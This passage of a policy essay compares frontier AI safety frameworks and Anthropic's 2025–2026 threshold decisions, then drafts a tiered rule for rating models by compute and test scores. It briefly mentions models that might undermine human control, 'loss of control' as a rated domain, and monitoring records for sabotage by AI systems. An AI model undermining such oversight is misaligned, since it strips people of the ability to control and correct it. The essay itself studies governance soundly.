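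The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research, and models that might undermine human control. It also sets earlier alert thresholds so the company can prepare before a model reaches a critical level.

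All three companies try to identify when AI starts to speed up AI research, but they set the threshold at different levels.

| Framework | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
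| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher exists, or a generation of progress takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold increase. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially", so whether the company met it would depend on how that word is interpreted. Federal agencies had similar trouble comparing their systems before they had the common scale in FIPS 199.

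Each company also decides in its own way. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, see the report afterward. The report needs their approval only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

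At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind assigns approval to the "appropriate corporate governance body", so outsiders cannot tell from the framework who is answerable.

Anthropic's trust has some indirect power. It will generally elect a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the company's initial public offering. The trust could change the board that oversees the chief executive, but this would be a slow way to correct one rating. A company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

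### May 2025: a higher tier without a finding

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, although the company had not concluded that the model needed them.

The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. This did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, because the trial was small and a good plan does not guarantee a weapon. But Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it, as it had been able to do for every earlier model.

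Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed release under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if the company could show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it had to treat the model as having crossed them, and then check that the model did not need even stronger safeguards. Anthropic called its decision to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4 precautionary and provisional, and said it might adjust them if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

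The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block conversations about such weapons. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security measures against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held it. These protections mainly affected a narrow set of dangerous questions, so a mistaken upgrade would have little effect on most users, whereas mistakenly staying at ASL-2 could have helped someone build a weapon.

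Under CMMC, a program manager with doubts about a drawing can similarly pick the higher level, but has no say over what that level requires. Anthropic both chose the tier and set its requirements. Eight days before the release, it had amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access and skill. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but the company lowered one of the tier's requirements just before it had to meet it, and didn't need anyone else's permission.

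OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached the High threshold. Anthropic's provisional tier became a lasting one. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections for known chemical and biological weapons.

### November 2026: a threshold met on expected progress

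One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research is through the pace of progress across models. The company must "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

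The policy explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, computation grows threefold and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means two such gains in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computation still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

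Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that a doubling requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on both labor and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and computation stays fixed, progress grows with the square root of labor, so the company needs the equivalent of four to nine times as much labor. Cotra put the figure at perhaps ten because good ideas also become harder to find. A twofold speedup in an employee's work with AI is therefore not evidence that the threshold has been met.

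Earlier in the year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey and said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic updated the threshold before publishing its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August.

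The public version of that report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

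The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the measurements are nowhere near precise enough to establish a 1.5% difference. METR said that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

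METR published a wider study on the same day. Anthropic had given METR internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

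The public evidence leaves considerable doubt. On Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark score, progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made later progress look faster by comparison. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

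The same data could support either answer. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the public report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its own answer over 15 days, in documents for investors:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors or the public |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward |
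| November 2 | It had failed to identify one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

The November 9 statement comes from the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety. Both statements can be true, because the November 10 statement rates the company's research, not a particular model. Neither CMMC nor FedRAMP has a tier of that kind.

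There is good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. A company that waits for proof may recognize an acceleration only once it is well under way, as Anthropic had just admitted it had done. Acting early also fits the precautionary approach Anthropic took in May 2025.

Outsiders cannot check an expectation they have not seen. As Zinner points out, the filing does not identify the future models, the size of the acceleration or its timing, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Readers could at least argue about the two-and-a-half-fold result in the Opus 4 trial, although it was imperfect evidence.

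The determination appeared in a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic and some existing shareholders were preparing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. US law makes companies liable for material misstatements when they sell shares. Anthropic has not said that this is why it disclosed the finding there. But investors had a legal claim to accurate information that the general public did not, and the risk of liability gave the company a reason to be accurate, much as the False Claims Act gives defense contractors a reason to score themselves honestly.

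The policy does not require Anthropic to stop training models now that it has met the threshold. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, more thorough tests of its models' behavior and of its safeguards, and central records of all critical AI development, which it will search for suspicious activity by employees or AI systems. It has also committed to delay development if it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

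Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. For the next risk reports, the policy calls for review by at least one external party with no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewer can see almost everything and publish its disagreement, but it cannot change the rating, whereas a DIBCAC assessment overrides a contractor's self-assessment.

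## What a tier-assignment rule for frontier AI models would need

CMMC and FedRAMP rules identify an official who makes each tier binding. For frontier AI models, US law gives no one that role, and several other parts of the two programs have only loose counterparts.

| Element | CMMC and FedRAMP | Closest counterpart for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object rated | A contract (CMMC); an agency's system or a provider's service (FedRAMP) | A model, a developer or a developer's research, depending on the law or company |
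| Evidence when the tier is set | The legal category of the information, or the harm a security failure would do | Planned compute and spending before training; capabilities only after testing |
| Rater | The program office; the agency or provider | Usually the developer |
| Official who makes it binding | The contracting officer; the authorizing official | The European Commission in the EU; nobody under US law |
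| Doubt | One critical item raises the whole contract or system | The EU presumes systemic risk above a compute threshold; Anthropic's 2025 policy treated a threshold it could not rule out as crossed |
| Appeal | A challenge to a CUI designation, or a bid protest | Reassessment by the Commission, then the EU's courts; none in the US |
| Waiver | An acquisition executive can waive a CMMC assessment; an agency can accept a lower FedRAMP class with compensating controls | An EU provider can argue that its model is an exception |
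| Verification | The company, a private assessor or DIBCAC | The developer's own tests and mostly voluntary outside reviews; the Commission can also evaluate models |

### Testing depends on the tier, and the tier depends on testing

DoD can classify a drawing before it signs a contract, and an assessor's findings at the machine shop won't change what the drawing shows. An AI developer knows the size of a training run in advance but learns what the model can do largely by testing it. Thorough tests are expensive, so a sensible rule would reserve them for models in the higher tiers, but nobody knows which models belong in those tiers until someone has tested them.

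*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) suggests that regulators use training compute, a crude measure that is available early, to decide which models to examine more closely. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards each model needs. A developer might have to take some precautions as soon as its model crossed the compute threshold, but could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly recommends that compute trigger scrutiny but not directly determine high-stakes decisions.

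A model below the compute threshold may never get the tests that would show it belongs in a higher tier. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Regulators worried about models trained with 10^26 operations might therefore have to start looking at 5 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 20), half the EU's threshold. This would bring in many harmless models.

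### No customer to set the tier, and a model that keeps changing

A federal agency that buys an AI model could write a tier into the contract, as DoD does with CMMC. But a developer that sells to the public, or uses a model only internally, has no customer with that power. For those developers, Congress or a state would have to create an official with the authority to make a tier binding.

The federal government already blocks some model releases without a tier system. It regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria", according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A developer therefore cannot tell beforehand what it must do to get approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect put this approach into law.

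Models also change after someone has rated them. A developer can train a model further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing time on each question. Extra computing time makes many newer models noticeably better at hard problems, so a model could belong in a higher tier when it can work all night than when it answers within a minute. The sensitivity of the machine shop's drawing, by contrast, does not depend on the shop's computers.

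### What to base the tier on

Training compute is the easiest basis to apply because a developer can estimate it before training and the company that supplies the chips can check it. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year, which would be hard to hide. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, because they cannot afford such runs.

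But compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in a California bill of that year. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources that went into it, as long as developers made progress mainly by enlarging the first stage of training. Progress now depends less on enlarging that stage.

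Even how to count training compute is disputed. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later stages usually added about 1% more compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10% to 20%. The smaller example model in the previous section crosses the EU's threshold only if its reinforcement learning is counted.

Measured capability is much closer to what regulators care about. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous however cheaply its developer trained it. But test results arrive late, and they are hard to interpret, as Anthropic found with Opus 4. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the dangerous properties are still too "murky and contested" to serve as a legal trigger.

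The harm a model can do depends partly on where it is used, as NIST recognized when it let officials adjust ratings for context. A model could do less harm as a shop's customer service agent than as the operator of a chemical plant. But a rule based only on the setting would not apply until someone put the model to use, and by then a thief might have copied it. ARI also points to evidence that models can reach dangerous thresholds while a company is still using them only internally.

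Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer instead, for example on its annual spending on AI research or compute. This covers risks not tied to any single model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or leaks a new training method. It also avoids arguments about which training run produced which model. The main problem is that it treats all of a company's models alike and does not cover a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

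### Who should do the rating

Developers know their models best and see the results first, but a developer that rates its own model has a conflict of interest, since a high rating can mean delay, extra cost and lost sales. ARI accepts that the companies have the deepest expertise, and wants them to contribute to safety standards without writing them. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, made the same point when she said "No industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

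A regulator can order a company to comply and may have to defend the order in court. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and several other agencies publish AI hazard levels, and the safeguards required at each, within six months. The levels would be based on the way the government already grades nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. A regulator would have difficulty finding staff who understand the technology well enough to question the companies' experts.

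That is an argument for giving the job of rating models to a specialist government testing body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. It also warns that CAISI's capacity limits how strong a testing requirement can be. If its staff cannot keep up with new models, they have to let some through with little testing or delay them all.

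Independent auditors could take on more of the work as the number of models grows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and more than 30 others, describes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest roughly matches today's limited outside testing, while the highest would be "treaty-grade", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how dangerous a model is. DoD's Basic, Medium and High assessments of 2020 were also ranked by confidence. A tier rule could use the AI Assurance Levels to specify how thorough an audit each tier needs.

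The usual worry about auditors is who pays them. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Even with a guaranteed fee, an evaluator may be lenient to keep the contract next year. ARI's solution is to have two auditors for each type of risk, one picked by the developer and one assigned by the government, once enough qualified auditors exist.

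Lawfare discusses another candidate for assigning tiers, a self-regulatory organization that all frontier developers would have to obey. A company could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to federal court. This would involve industry experts in the ratings, but the organization would need strong safeguards to keep its largest members from controlling it.

### A draft rule

No basis for assigning tiers is good enough alone, and neither is any rater, but some can make up for the weaknesses of others. Compute and spending figures are available early, before capability can be measured. Developers can rate many low-risk models, which leaves government testers free to rate the few in the highest tiers.

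The following rule illustrates one way to combine these elements. In it, "the regulator" means a new office in the Commerce Department, as in the three bills before Congress.

1. Before training a general-purpose model with 10^24 operations or more, the developer gives the regulator an estimate of the total compute, including later stages of training, with a margin of error. It also reports what it spent on training AI models in the past year. The regulator can bring in a smaller model by written decision.
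2. The model receives a provisional tier. It starts in Tier 3 if the top of the compute estimate reaches 10^26. It starts in Tier 2 if the top reaches 10^25 or the developer spent at least $100 million. Other models start in Tier 1.
3. The provisional tier determines who tests the model: the developer in Tier 1, an auditor assigned by the regulator in Tier 2, and a government team in Tier 3. It also determines how well the developer must protect the model from theft during training.
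4. The testers give the model a score in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The score is the percentage of test tasks the model completes. A domain reaches Tier 2 at 40 and Tier 3 at 70. The top of the 95% confidence interval counts, based on all the tests so far.
5. The model takes the highest tier it reaches in any domain. If that is above its provisional tier, the testers for the higher tier repeat the tests. Restrictions on users follow each domain's own score, so a model in Tier 3 only for cyberattacks does not need Tier 3 restrictions on biology.
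6. The regulator confirms or changes the tier within 30 days of the final test and publishes its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the developer can release a Tier 1 or Tier 2 model with the safeguards for that tier. A Tier 3 model has to wait.
7. The developer can appeal to a panel outside the regulator and then to federal court, but the tier applies in the meantime. Only the head of the regulator can waive an assessment, in writing and for a limited time. Nobody can waive the safeguards.
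8. Before adding tools, training or access that could raise a score, the developer must get a new rating for the affected domains. It must report any unexpected jump in ability within four business days.

Most of these steps adapt something that already exists.

| Step | Where it comes from | What is new here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Compute as a first filter, from Heim and Koessler; 10^25 and the power to add models, from the EU; 10^26 and $100 million, from ARI | The 10^24 minimum; either figure is enough, whereas ARI requires both |
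| 3 | Auditors assigned by the government and government examiners, both from ARI; government assessment of the top tier, from CMMC | Dividing the testers by tier |
| 4 | The five domains, from ARI; counting doubt as a reason for a higher tier, from Anthropic's 2025 policy | The scores of 40 and 70 |
| 5 | The high-water mark, from FIPS 200 | Repeating the tests at the higher tier |
| 6 | Government approval before release, from the MONITOR Act | The deadline and what happens if the regulator misses it |
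| 7 | Appeals, from Lawfare; waivers, from CMMC | Keeping the tier in force during an appeal |
| 8 | Four business days, which ARI proposes for major changes in automated research | Applying it to all five domains |

The scores are the least realistic part of the rule. Developers have no common set of tests whose results mean the same thing for every model, and a score of 70 out of 100 for manipulation may never be comparable to a 70 for cyberattacks. Someone would have to build those tests before the rule could work.

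### Three invented models

The table shows only each model's highest-scoring domain. The first round of testing uses 240 tasks.

| | Large model | Borderline model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 400 billion, 50 trillion | 250 billion, 60 trillion | 50 billion, 15 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 1.2 × 10^26, ±10% | 9 × 10^25, ±15% | 4.5 × 10^24, ±10% |
| Top of the estimate | 1.32 × 10^26 | 1.04 × 10^26 | 4.95 × 10^24 |
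| Developer's spending on training | $600 million | $300 million | $20 million |
| Provisional tier | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| First tester | Government team | Government team | The developer |
| Highest score (95% interval) | Cyberattacks, 52 (46–58) | Cyberattacks, 66 (60–72) | Biological weapons, 48 (42–54) |
| Tier after the first round | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The large model drops a tier, so its developer can relax the Tier 3 precautions it had to take during training. Those precautions cost money and turned out to be unnecessary, but a lower starting tier could have let someone steal a dangerous model before anyone knew it was dangerous.

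The borderline model is close to the line twice. Its planned compute is below 10^26, but the top of the estimate is not, so it starts in Tier 3. Its score is also below 70, but the interval reaches 72, so it stays there. For a score of p (as a fraction) on n tasks, the interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.66 and n = 240, the margin is about 6 points. Halving it requires four times as many tasks, so suppose the testers add 720 and the overall score stays at 66. The interval narrows to 63–69, and the model moves down to Tier 2. Because every test counts toward the score, the developer cannot repeat the first round until it gets a lucky result.

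The formula accounts only for the chance that the testers picked unusually easy or hard tasks, not for the chance that they failed to bring out the model's full ability. Better instructions or a new hacking tool might add 10 points, so the regulator could reasonably keep this model in Tier 3 if the testers had little time to experiment.

The biology model uses less than a twentieth of the compute needed for Tier 3, but its developer trained it on papers and laboratory instructions. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, but it would not have covered this model, which learned from text. The developer's test puts the model in Tier 2, so an assigned auditor repeats the test and gets 61 (55–67), and the regulator confirms Tier 2.

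Six months later, the company wants to connect the model to software that designs DNA. The auditor retests it with the software and gets 71 (65–77). The model is now provisionally in Tier 3, and a government team has to assess it before customers can use the new feature.

The rule depends on the developer reporting the first test honestly. If it had reported 33 instead of 48, the interval would have been 27–39 and the auditor would never have seen the model. CMMC has the same problem when a drawing that should be marked is not.

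### Objections to the draft

Developers will not want to reveal how their models work, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. Government testers can see confidential material, as DIBCAC does, and the regulator could publish the tier with a summary of its reasons. This would protect the secrets, but outsiders would have to trust the government's testers instead of the company's, a problem similar to the one with METR's redacted study of Anthropic. Letting the appeals panel see the full record would help a company that thinks its tier is too high, but members of the public who think it is too low still could not check.

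Delay is a more immediate problem. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft also allows 30 days, but that period begins only after testing, which for the borderline model includes 720 extra tasks. Knowing the provisional tier before training lets testers prepare, which should save some time.

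Companies may prefer to limit the government's power to hold a model back. Anthropic's draft bill would allow this only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft rule makes the borderline model wait because the testers are unsure of its score. Anthropic's bill would certainly not allow that, since such uncertainty is not an imminent risk.

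An imminent risk needs a faster process than tier assignment. ARI proposes emergency orders that take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The regulator could use one if a low-tier model suddenly proved dangerous.

The shortage of expertise looks more manageable for AI than the shortage of assessors did for CMMC. Suppose five developers each submit four Tier 3 models a year, and a government team needs six weeks to assess each one. One team could assess about eight models a year, so three teams could handle all 20. By comparison, DIBCAC was expected to do 500 Level 3 assessments a year. The hard part would be competing with the developers for staff, and ARI suggests using the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory.

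Tier 2 would be harder to staff because, according to ARI, there is no healthy market of independent auditors yet. Demand for auditors is about to rise even without a tier rule, since Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to game it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to count compute in ways that keep their models just below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several possible loopholes and still supports thresholds, because they are an easy way to identify models that may be dangerous. Under the draft, a company that understated its compute would gain less than under a rule based on compute alone, because any developer that spent $100 million would still get an outside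 tester, and the scores would determine the final tier.

A small developer could get a lower score by testing its own model gently. The regulator could discourage this by retesting some Tier 1 models at random. Suppose it retests one in ten, and a developer would earn an extra $50 million by hiding a high score for a year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The maximum fine for one violation lasting a year would be $365 million, but with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine is only $36.5 million, which is less than the developer would gain. Retesting one model in five would raise the expected fine to $73 million. Even that may not deter a company as small as the biology model's developer, which would probably go bankrupt long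 before it paid the full fine.
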